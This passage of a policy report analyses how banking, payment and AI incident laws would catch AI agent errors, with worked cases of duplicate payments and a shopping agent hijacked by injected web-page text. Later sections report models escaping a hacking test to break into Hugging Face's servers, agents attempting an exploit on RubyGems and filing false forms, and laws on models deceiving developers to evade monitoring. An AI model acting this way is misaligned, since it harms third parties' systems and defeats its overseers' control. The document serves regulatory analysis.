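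CPS 230, which took effect in July 2025, covers operational risk more generally and does not require a compromise of security. A bank must report an operational incident within 72 hours if it determines that the incident is likely to have a material impact on its finances or its ability to maintain critical operations. It has 24 hours to report a disruption to a critical operation that exceeds the limits the bank has set. Case A is clearly an operational incident, but 90,000 euros is not material to a bank with 400,000 customers. CPS 230 also requires banks to identify, escalate and record near misses internally, so APRA could find case B in the bank's records even if the bank never reported it.

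In late 2025 APRA examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds were using AI. APRA (2026) reported the results in a letter dated 30 April to all the firms it supervises. It found that firms' identity and access management systems had not yet adjusted to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents". It named prompt injection, data leakage and the manipulation of autonomous agents among the common attack routes. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly where it acted autonomously, and few firms monitored their models continuously.

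In the letter, APRA also said it had seen limited evidence that firms' contracts with AI suppliers contained specific terms on audit rights, model changes or incident notification. It expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools, involve humans in high-risk decisions and control what agents can do. These terms and controls affect who would notice an agent's error.

None of this changed firms' notification duties. APRA strongly encouraged firms to contact its risk specialists early about unexpected or heightened AI risks, but it set no trigger or deadline. It described its existing framework as technology-neutral and said it would consider whether further policy was needed.

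The letter could still affect what firms report, because of a second duty in CPS 234. Within ten business days of discovering a material weakness in its security controls, a bank must tell APRA about it if the bank does not expect to fix it in a timely manner, even if no incident has occurred. If APRA's findings lead a bank to check its own agents and it discovers that dozens of them have access to systems they don't need, it may have to report a weakness, unless it can remove the excess permissions within a few days. This is one of the more useful duties in financial regulation for agents, because a supervisor can learn about excessive permissions before an agent misuses them.

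### The UK's rules from March 2027

New UK rules on operational incidents take effect on 18 March 2027. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, has parallel rules that start the same day, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Firms will report to all the financial regulators using one form and one portal. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Looking Ahead* (2026), the regime will operate alongside data protection law and the EU's DORA, where that applies.

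An operational incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a firm's operations. It must also either disrupt a service to an outside user or affect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that user's data. The definition requires no attacker. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who uploads a faulty payment file. The firm's checks miss the mismatched transactions, and money goes to the wrong places. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake.

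However, the example involves a high volume of transactions and many users, and the threshold for reporting is high. The firm must reasonably believe that the incident poses a risk of "intolerable levels of harm" to consumers, from which they cannot easily recover, or a risk to the safety and soundness of the firm or others in the market, or to the stability, integrity or reputation of the financial system.

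Some firms asked the FCA for numerical thresholds, and others wanted more room for judgement. The FCA declined to set thresholds because the rules cover firms of very different sizes, but its case studies for payment firms contain figures. In one, a reportable incident lasts more than two hours and affects over 5,000 users and more than 10% of the firm's normal payments, worth over £100,000 in total. Others involve more than £5 million of payments or 50,000 users. Case A lasted far longer than two hours, but its 40 payments, worth 90,000 euros, fall short of all the other figures. Case C affects customers' data if someone unauthorised saw it, but 3,000 records would probably not pose a risk of intolerable harm unless they contained something like passwords or enough information to empty accounts.

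A firm should report as soon as practicable, and the FCA expects this to be within 24 hours. The law firm TLT stresses in *New FCA rules on operational incident reporting* that this period starts when the firm determines that the incident meets a threshold, not when it detects the incident. Payment service providers keep their existing deadline of four hours after first detecting an incident.

Several firms asked the FCA to exclude near misses, and it did. A firm does not have to use the new process for a failed attack, or for an incident contained before it met a threshold. This would normally exclude Case B. But the FCA also reminded firms that they may have to report near misses under its older, more general rules.

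### Singapore, Canada and Korea

Singapore gives banks one of the world's shortest reporting deadlines. Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's technology risk rules, a bank must report a system malfunction or security incident within one hour of discovering it if the incident severely and widely affects the bank's operations or materially affects its service to customers. The bank must also submit a root cause report within 14 days. The one-hour deadline makes sense for a failed payment network, but cases A and C would probably not be severe enough to trigger it.

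Canada has a much broader test. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises Canadian banks, asks them in a 2021 advisory to report within 24 hours any incident that affects or could affect their operations. The listed signs of a reportable incident include effects on payment services or the confidentiality of customer information, and a report to the privacy commissioner. The advisory sets no minimum number of customers or amount of money, and the Office encourages banks to report if they are unsure. A cautious bank would probably report both cases. This duty covers technology incidents in general. Schwab and colleagues found that Canada has no separate duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

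Korea has gone further towards having firms report incidents before they happen. Under its 2026 AI guidelines for the financial sector, according to Schwab and colleagues, a company should immediately tell its supervisor about an AI incident that has occurred or may occur and that risks becoming systemic.

This applies only if the feared incident threatens the wider financial system, which excludes all four cases at a single medium-sized bank. The guidelines, which took effect on 22 June, set no deadline in hours and no penalty. Korea's Financial Services Commission describes them as self-regulatory and recommends that each company apply them at its own discretion (*FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies*, 2026).

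For now, Korea's guidelines also treat AI as an aid that requires human supervision. A bank that let an agent make payments on its own would already be departing from them. The Commission expects agents to play a larger part in payments. It plans to consider rules on their authority and responsibility, followed by tests in a controlled setting.

| Rules | What makes an incident reportable | First deadline | Case A | Case C |
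|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | A critical service affected, plus malicious access or two thresholds | Four hours from classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | Probably, if the payments were customers' | Depends on whether the leak affected a critical service |
| US 36-hour rule | Material disruption, actual or likely | 36 hours from determination | No | No, but older guidance may apply |
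| New York's Part 500 | Likely material harm, ransomware, or a duty to notify another body | 72 hours from determination | No | Only if someone misused the access and another body must hear |
| Australia's CPS 234 and CPS 230 | Material effect, or for security incidents a report to another regulator | 72 hours from awareness | No | If potentially material, or reported elsewhere |
| UK rules from March 2027 | A risk of intolerable harm to consumers, or a risk to the firm or the market | 24 hours from determination | No | Probably not |
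| Singapore's technology risk rules | A severe and widespread effect, or a material effect on customers' service | One hour from discovery | No | Probably not |
| Canada's advisory | An actual or potential effect, with a broad list of signs | 24 hours | Probably | Probably |
| Korea's AI guidelines | An actual or feared AI incident that could become systemic | Immediately, but voluntary | No | No |

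### Anything the supervisor would reasonably expect to know

The table omits the duties that most weaken the claim that there is a reporting gap. Principle 11 of the FCA's rules requires a firm to tell the regulator anything about the firm that the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. The PRA has an almost identical rule. Both rules already apply, whether or not there is a data breach, an outage or an attacker, and whatever technology is involved.

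Even case D could fall under Principle 11, although the bank suffered no incident of its own under the cyber rules. If its agent's false forms went to a tax office or a court, the FCA could well expect the bank to report this. A related rule, SUP 15.3.1R, requires a firm to notify the FCA immediately of any matter that could significantly damage the firm's reputation, or that could both affect its ability to provide adequate services and seriously harm a customer. It also covers matters that may occur in the foreseeable future.

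The FCA's rules on fraud, errors and irregularities come close to case A. A firm must report certain events of this kind, including irregularities in its accounting or other records, if they are significant. In judging significance, it has to consider the combined loss from a group of related incidents, and whether a pattern of incidents reflects weak internal controls. The bank could say that its records accurately show the 40 payments, so there is no irregularity in them. It would find it harder to say that the FCA has no interest in a payments agent that repeated the same error for three days. Case B is simpler, because somebody was trying to commit fraud through the bank, and only its significance is in doubt. (Whether the bank authorised the payments in case A is a separate legal question, and Principle 11 does not depend on the answer.)

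The FCA enforces these duties. In 2019 it fined Bank of Scotland £45.5 million for failing to disclose suspicions of fraud at its Reading office. The bank had identified suspicious conduct in 2007 but did not fully disclose it until 2009.

The rules therefore entitle UK financial regulators to be told about all four cases if they are serious enough. The weakness is that the bank is the first to judge whether they are. An agent's mistake is likely to be discovered by staff in operations or IT, who may correct it without considering whether a supervisor would want to know. Correcting one duplicate payment of 2,250 euros looks routine. Only someone who sees all 40 would have reason to contact the FCA, and a bank without good records of its agents' actions may have nobody who sees them all.

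Firms also find it hard to know what a regulator reasonably expects when a technology is new. The FCA's guidance on near misses mentions a failed denial-of-service attack, in which someone tries to overwhelm a system with traffic, and incidents that a firm contained in time, but it does not discuss agents. Two careful banks could experience the same prompt injection and disagree about whether to report it, and the FCA would find it difficult to punish either. The Bank of Scotland case, by contrast, concerned suspected fraud by a person, on a scale that left little room for doubt.

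Notices of this kind go through a firm's usual supervisory contacts instead of the incident form. That suits an unusual event that needs explaining, but it makes events harder to count or compare across firms. A supervisor could hear about one bank's duplicate payments in a phone call and another's in an email, without anyone noticing that both banks use the same agent.

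## Does a payment an agent should not have made count as unauthorised?

Customers can discover an agent's bad payment on their statements. Their claims fall under payment law, which mainly settles who bears a loss. A bank normally has to refund a payment the customer did not authorise, but the customer normally bears the loss from one they did authorise. Whether a payment counts as authorised also affects what regulators learn, because fraud statistics count the two kinds separately.

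In case A, the bank's own agent sent the 40 duplicates. If it took the money from customers' accounts, each customer had agreed to only one payment. The second was therefore unauthorised, or at least incorrectly executed, under EU and UK law, and the bank must put it right. US customers would also get their money back, but the duplicates would count as "incorrect" transfers, another kind of error that banks must correct. This is because Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts, excludes transfers that the bank itself initiates from its definition of an unauthorised transfer, as the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB) sets out in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. If the agent was paying the bank's own suppliers, the bank was the payer and has to recover the money from them.

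Payment law is harder to apply when the agent works for the customer. Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent their card details and asks it to buy a particular camera, but it buys the wrong item for $600. The agent may have misread the request, exceeded a spending limit, or followed instructions hidden on a web page. In each case, the bank that issued the card sees a $600 purchase with the correct card details.

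### Consent under EU and UK law

Under PSD2, the EU's current payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, according to the law firm Ashurst. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which implemented the directive, contain the same test. The payer and the bank agree in their contract how the payer gives consent. If the payer denies having consented, the bank must prove that they did, and a record that somebody used the card correctly is not necessarily enough.

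These rules suit a person who approves one payment at a time. The user of an agent approves a task, and the agent chooses the payment later. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes about whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the core issue is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave.

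Many online payments also require strong customer authentication, a check that combines two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Pinsent Masons points out that the payer has to be aware of the amount and the payee, and the check often needs a human to be present. If the customer approves "600 dollars to a camera shop" on their phone, the payment is very hard to call unauthorised, even though the approval screen may not have shown which camera the agent chose.

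The EU is about to replace much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. The April compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the consent test and adds that a payment is not authorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the user's consent. Before a bank concludes that a customer authorised a disputed payment, it must invite the customer to explain what happened. The bank may not learn that an agent was involved until then.

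The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but Parliament still has to vote on the text. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, according to PwC Legal, so banks probably won't have to follow them before late 2028.

The UK has started its own review. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, acknowledges that the 2017 regulations predate the development of AI and may not fully accommodate agents. It asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability need updating. The government's *Payments Forward Plan* (2026) scheduled a response for the last quarter of 2026. Payment Expert (2026) reported that the FCA said in March it would consider whether agentic payments need new or different regulation.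 The same month, the four regulators behind the DRCF paper agreed that agents do not fall outside existing UK regimes, but that does not settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment it should not have made.

### The American exclusion

Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that does not benefit the consumer. It excludes transfers by anyone the consumer "furnished" with the means of access, such as a card or code, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, so the consumer bears the whole cost.

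Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies this to AI. The law firm reads the rules as making a user who hands over credentials responsible for how they are used, whether the recipient is human or software, even if the agent goes beyond what the user intended. Goodwin considers this question "largely settled" between customers and banks. However, the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, concluded after a symposium with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates that the existing rules have an "uncertain application" to payments by agents.

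Part of the uncertainty comes from the word "person", which in Regulation E means a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. This hardly matters for an ordinary mistake. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer initiated the payment. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, the consumer had furnished that company with the card details. The payment counts as authorised either way, so Goodwin seems right about mistakes. Its conclusion is less secure when an outsider has taken control of the agent.

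These rules cover debit cards and bank transfers. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, uses a slightly different definition, but its commentary also makes cardholders liable when someone they gave the card to exceeds the authority given. Cardholders' right to dispute goods that a shop failed to deliver as agreed doesn't help here, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

### Three reasons for the same wrong purchase

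The table gives the likely classification of the 600-dollar purchase, assuming the customer used a debit card and did not personally approve the final payment.

| What went wrong | EU and UK law | US Regulation E | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request | Probably authorised | Authorised | Whether consent to a shopping task covers a purchase outside it |
| The agent exceeded a spending limit | Arguably unauthorised | Authorised, unless the customer had already withdrawn the agent's authority at the bank | Whether a limit counts if the bank never knew of it |
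| The agent followed injected text | Probably unauthorised | Unclear | Whether the attacker or the agent initiated the payment |

If the agent misreads the request and buys the wrong camera, the customer still wanted it to spend roughly that much at that kind of shop. A bank can reasonably argue that the customer consented to the payment, and that the wrong camera is a matter for the customer, the shop and the agent's operator. In Europe, the customer's position is much better if they asked the agent only to find a camera, because they then consented to no payment at all. Under Regulation E, having asked only for a search may not help the customer, since they had still furnished the card details.

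European and British consumers can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days, so a customer who notices the mistake quickly may not need to involve the bank. American consumers have no such general right and depend on the shop's returns policy.

Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a US law firm, worries that banks may bear the risk of agents' mistakes, and points out that Regulation E treats an "incorrect" transfer as a separate kind of error from an unauthorised one. This seems unlikely to help the customer, because the agent made its mistake when it chose the camera, and the bank then sent the right amount to the right shop, as instructed.

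Suppose the customer had told the agent to spend no more than 400 dollars. In Europe, the customer can argue that they consented only to payments up to that limit. The bank can reply that it never saw the limit and that the contract treats correct card details as consent. Neither argument is obviously wrong. In the United States, the customer probably bears the loss, because the commentary about the co-worker who exceeds their authority closely fits these facts.

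A limit that the customer sets with the bank is much stronger. Under the new EU regulation, banks must offer customers spending limits and refuse any payment order that exceeds them. If a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours, unless the customer has opted out of the delay. The delay is meant to give fraud victims time to realise what is happening, but it would also stop an agent from raising a limit and spending the money straight away.

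With **injected text**, hidden instructions on a web page make the agent buy from a fraudster's shop. The new EU wording fits this case well, because an outsider caused or changed the payment without the customer's consent. The bank's best reply is that the customer's own agent placed the order, using details the customer had willingly given it.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters persuaded a customer to transfer £700,000 abroad. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank's duty under English law was to carry out her instructions, because she had authorised the payments herself. Mrs Philipp knew she was making the payments and was wrong about the reason for them, whereas the owner of a hijacked agent may not know about the payment at all. That difference should matter, but a bank might argue that deceiving a customer's agent is the same as deceiving the customer, and it could take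 a court to settle the question.

In the United States, the answer depends on how the fraudster gets the money. Under the commentary to Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the card or code from the consumer through fraud. If the hidden text makes the agent reveal the card number and the fraudster then uses it, the customer has a good claim. If the agent itself makes the payment, the fraudster never held the card details, and the bank can rely on the exclusion for transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave access. Two attacks that cause the same loss could therefore have different results. The customer could also lose the claim if they received a benefit, such as a working camera they did not want.

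### What the fraud figures leave out

Banks in the EU and the UK regularly report payment fraud statistics to their regulators. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines, which also shaped the UK's return, the statistics cover unauthorised payments and payments that a fraudster manipulated the payer into making. Banks break the figures down by payment method, by whether the payer went through strong authentication, and by what the fraudster did, such as issuing or modifying a payment order. The breakdown has no category for payments by an AI agent.

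When an agent makes a purchase because it misread something, there is no fraudster, so these statistics will normally omit the payment, whoever bears the loss. The guidelines define unauthorised payments broadly enough to include some that were made without consent but involved no thief, but a bank would struggle to find a suitable category for reporting one.

A purchase made by a hijacked agent can also go unreported as fraud because, on a strict reading, it fits neither the unauthorised nor the authorised category. Suppose the bank rejects the customer's claim because the customer gave the agent the card details. The bank then treats the payment as authorised, so it does not count as unauthorised fraud. It counts as authorised fraud only if a fraudster manipulated the payer, and here the fraudster manipulated the agent.

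Suppose a bank's customers dispute 1,000 agent purchases of 600 dollars each in a year, and the bank accepts 50 of the claims as unauthorised. The disputed payments total 600,000 dollars, but the unauthorised-fraud figures rise by only 30,000 dollars. A bank with the same agents and customers that accepted fewer claims would report less fraud.

The United States collects less of this information. The Federal Reserve asks debit card issuers about fraud losses in a survey every two years, and it has published a voluntary scheme for classifying fraud. The first step in that scheme is to decide whether an authorised or an unauthorised party initiated the payment, which is unclear when an agent follows injected text.

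PSD2 contains two narrow reporting duties, which the new EU regulation would keep with some changes. A bank that withholds a refund because it suspects the customer of fraud (or, under the new text, refuses one because it has concluded that there was fraud) must tell a national authority why. A bank must also report the incident immediately if it blocks a payment initiation service over unauthorised or fraudulent access. These services are regulated companies that start bank payments for customers. Reports under the second duty could reveal an agent's bad payments if the agent's operator needed a payment initiation licence, but whether it would is an open question, which Ashurst raises. The duty would not cover an agent that types card details into a shop's website.

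### Crime reports, complaints and loss records

Banks send suspicious activity reports to financial crime units when they suspect a crime. An agent's misreading gives them no reason to suspect one. A hijacked purchase does, but US banks generally have to report only suspicious transactions of at least 5,000 dollars, so they would not have to report a single 600-dollar payment unless they connected it with others. The UK and the EU set no minimum amount. In case B, the reversed account change, a report could help investigators even though no money moved, because it would give them the fraudster's account number.

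The US suspicious activity report has boxes for types of fraud and a space for a written account, but no box for AI agents. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) can ask banks to add a search term to their reports to track a new problem, as it did in 2024 for deepfake fraud. Bank staff could use a term for AI agents only if they knew an agent was involved.

Complaints depend less on legal categories. A customer whose agent bought the wrong camera can complain whether or not the payment was authorised, and may well mention the agent. The US consumer finance regulator publishes customers' own descriptions of their complaints if they agree, so a researcher could search these for mentions of agents. UK firms mostly send the FCA totals by product and type of complaint, which don't show whether an agent was involved. Customers may also return the camera, or decide that a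 dispute isn't worth the effort, without ever complaining.

Banks also record their operational losses, partly because these losses can affect how much capital a bank must hold. International standards divide them into seven types. An agent's mistake would usually fall under "execution, delivery and process management", alongside data entry errors and the misuse of models or systems. Losses from a hijacked agent would probably fall under external fraud, and neither label shows that an agent was responsible.

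The standards set a usual minimum of 20,000 euros per loss event. Case A meets this minimum only if the bank treats the duplicate payments as one event worth 90,000 euros. If the bank records them as 40 separate errors, it could leave all of them out. The standards also deduct money the bank recovers, so the loss may disappear if the payees return the duplicates. The shopping purchase is absent because the bank loses nothing if the customer bears the cost, and a 600-dollar refund would be far below the minimum.

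### Recording what the user authorised

Several companies are developing ways to attach the user's instructions to an agent's payment. *Trust is the new infrastructure in agentic commerce*, by the consultancy 11:FS, describes the problem. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a hotel room in Paris for up to £600. A £580 charge from a hotel is consistent with that request, but the same charge from an electronics shop is not. The card issuer can see the charge but may not see the instruction. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent scheme is designed to record what the customer authorised.

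Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. The website State of AI counts more than 60 institutional partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user approved. One kind sets conditions, such as a product and a maximum price, for purchases the agent will make alone. Another records the user's approval of a particular basket. A third shows the payment network and the card issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

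With the shopping agent, a mandate would be most useful for enforcing the spending limit. An issuer that could see a signed maximum of 400 dollars could refuse the 600-dollar payment, and one that paid anyway would find it harder to argue that the customer had consented. A mandate naming the right camera would also show that the agent had misread the request. But if the customer had asked only for "a good camera under 700 dollars", the mandate would support the issuer, because the wrong camera meets both conditions.

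It is harder to prove that injected text caused the payment. A mandate can show that the purchase differs from the request, but not whether the agent misunderstood the customer or followed injected instructions. An investigator would also need the agent's logs and a copy of the web page as the agent saw it, since the fraudster may have changed the page afterwards.

In the United States, even perfect evidence that an agent exceeded its authority might not get the customer a refund from the bank, because Regulation E makes customers liable for payments by someone who exceeds the authority they were given. The mandate would be more useful in a claim against the company that runs the agent, and Goodwin expects such disputes to carry the greater legal risk.

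Signing a mandate does not ensure that anyone enforces it. The payments company Sunrate argues in *Payment Protocols AI-driven Business Payments* (2026) that current protocols can establish who an agent is and carry the user's instructions, but cannot yet check each business payment against the limits and approval rules in force at the time. For example, a mandate signed on Monday may still permit a payment that the finance department prohibited on Tuesday.

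Banks need similar records for their own agents. In its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board, JPMorganChase recommends keeping enough information to reconstruct who authorised an important action and within what limits. The bank also wants firms to be able to tell an agent's actions from those of a person or ordinary software.

The marker that AP2 sends to card issuers could help regulators make the same distinction. If issuers kept it, they could calculate what share of agent payments are disputed, however they decided each claim. The payments industry does not yet organise its dispute figures this way. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, Visa's October 2026 rules give agent platforms new duties but do not create separate dispute rules for agents.

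## Do the new AI incident laws catch what the older rules miss?

New AI incident laws in the EU and three American states catch very few of the agent errors that data protection, cyber and banking rules miss. They require companies to report certain failures of AI itself, even when there was no intruder, outage or exposed record. But most of their triggers require a death, an injury or very large losses, and the duty to report usually falls on the company that built the model, which may know nothing about a bank's duplicate payments.

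### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare with other definitions, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
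- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition covers harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. If a hospital's agent cancels an appointment and the patient becomes gravely ill as a result, that counts as indirect harm. But the harm must have happened, so a near miss does not count. A power cut that engineers repair by the evening may not count either, because it may not be "irreversible".

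The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of these terms are undefined or vague. The third harm is the hardest to interpret because it lacks the word "serious". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so on a literal reading almost any GDPR violation by an AI system would be a serious incident. But under the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale are reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. One example is credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions.

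### Two duties for two kinds of provider

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on such models. Article 55 gives no number of days, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has published a reporting template, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

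Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The high-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring but not paying invoices. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other harms. The report normally goes to a national authority. A provider that fails to report can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*.

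Banks get a further exemption. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on a provider, Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. This is meant to spare companies from reporting the same event twice. But if a bank builds its own credit-scoring agent, DORA would largely determine which of the agent's other failures the bank has to report.

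The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed rules seem to include those that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 has little to apply to before December 2027, although Schwab and colleagues count it as already in force.

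The amendment also requires a defined class of providers, mainly companies that supply both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, to report directly to the AI Office instead of through member states. Their deadlines and fines are unchanged. The amendment left the Article 55 duty in place. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

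California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of "frontier models" to report critical safety incidents. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Four kinds of event count:

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
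2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

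The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Gomez and colleagues identify the fourth kind as the only trigger in either SB 53 or the AI Act that clearly applies before anyone is harmed. That makes it the most promising trigger for agents, but it covers only deception of the *developer*. If a bank's agent hid its duplicate payments from the bank's staff, it would be deceiving the deployer, and SB 53 would not require a report.

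### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). An earlier version of New York's law had its own thresholds, including death or serious injury to at least 100 people.

New York's reporting duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state does (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor might find an incident that the developer missed or misjudged, but the audit does not make minor incidents reportable.

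| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
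| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |

Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026 that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test and into somebody else's systems. Whatever companies disclosed to federal agencies that autumn therefore seems to have been voluntary, including Anthropic's October briefing of the White House about its agents' false forms. In late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord promising four layers of controls and audits, but it does not create a statutory duty to report.

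### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The best real test of these laws so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

California's definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but the damage came nowhere near its billion-dollar threshold. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. The fourth kind of incident is more arguable, since the models did get around the limits of their test environment. OpenAI would have had to conclude both that the models used deception against the company and that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

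Whether EU law required a report is disputed. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the break-in, because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

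There is a decent case for their first conclusion. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI signed the code of practice, which sets a deadline for reporting them. Hugging Face also had servers compromised and access keys stolen, which might amount to serious harm to property. But the Commission's guidance is not binding, and a company can decline to sign the code. If an agent got into a server, read some files and left without damaging anything, a provider that hadn't signed the code could plausibly argue that no listed harm had occurred. OpenAI's report doesn't prove that reporting was required, because a cautious company might report an event without believing it had to.

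The break-in also happened during a test, which may put it outside the AI Act. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market", and that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model is released.

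The Commission's view makes more practical sense, since a hacked company suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. But an accidental escape does not fit easily within "testing in real-world conditions", which normally means a planned trial. If a court read the exclusion broadly, the Act would not cover most of the outward actions known so far, because providers were testing or training the models at the time.

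The AI Office may soon have to take a position. It judged OpenAI's report on the break-in insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as under investigation in October. Lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It was still assessing the replies in early December. Formal probes could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

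### The wiki, RubyGems and the false forms

OpenAI seems to interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly. In May 2026 its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and independent researchers concluded that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had not filed a formal incident report.

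On the wording of Article 3(49) alone, OpenAI has the better argument about whether it had to report. It had nothing to report if its own account is right, and even if the researchers are right that the agents attempted a break-in, an attempt that harms nobody falls outside the article. Soares and Euractiv both describe the missing report as one the Act required, though Euractiv adds that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be.

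The Commission reportedly confirmed that it had received OpenAI's incident report on the wiki episode, but eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. The accounts may conflict because OpenAI gave an informal notice and Euractiv counted only formal reports.

The wiki episode does not seem to have caused any of the four harms. The agents posted on a site that invites the public to edit it, and the moderator could delete what they wrote. Thousands of unwanted edits are a burden for a volunteer, but probably not "serious harm to property". The episode falls far below California's threshold.

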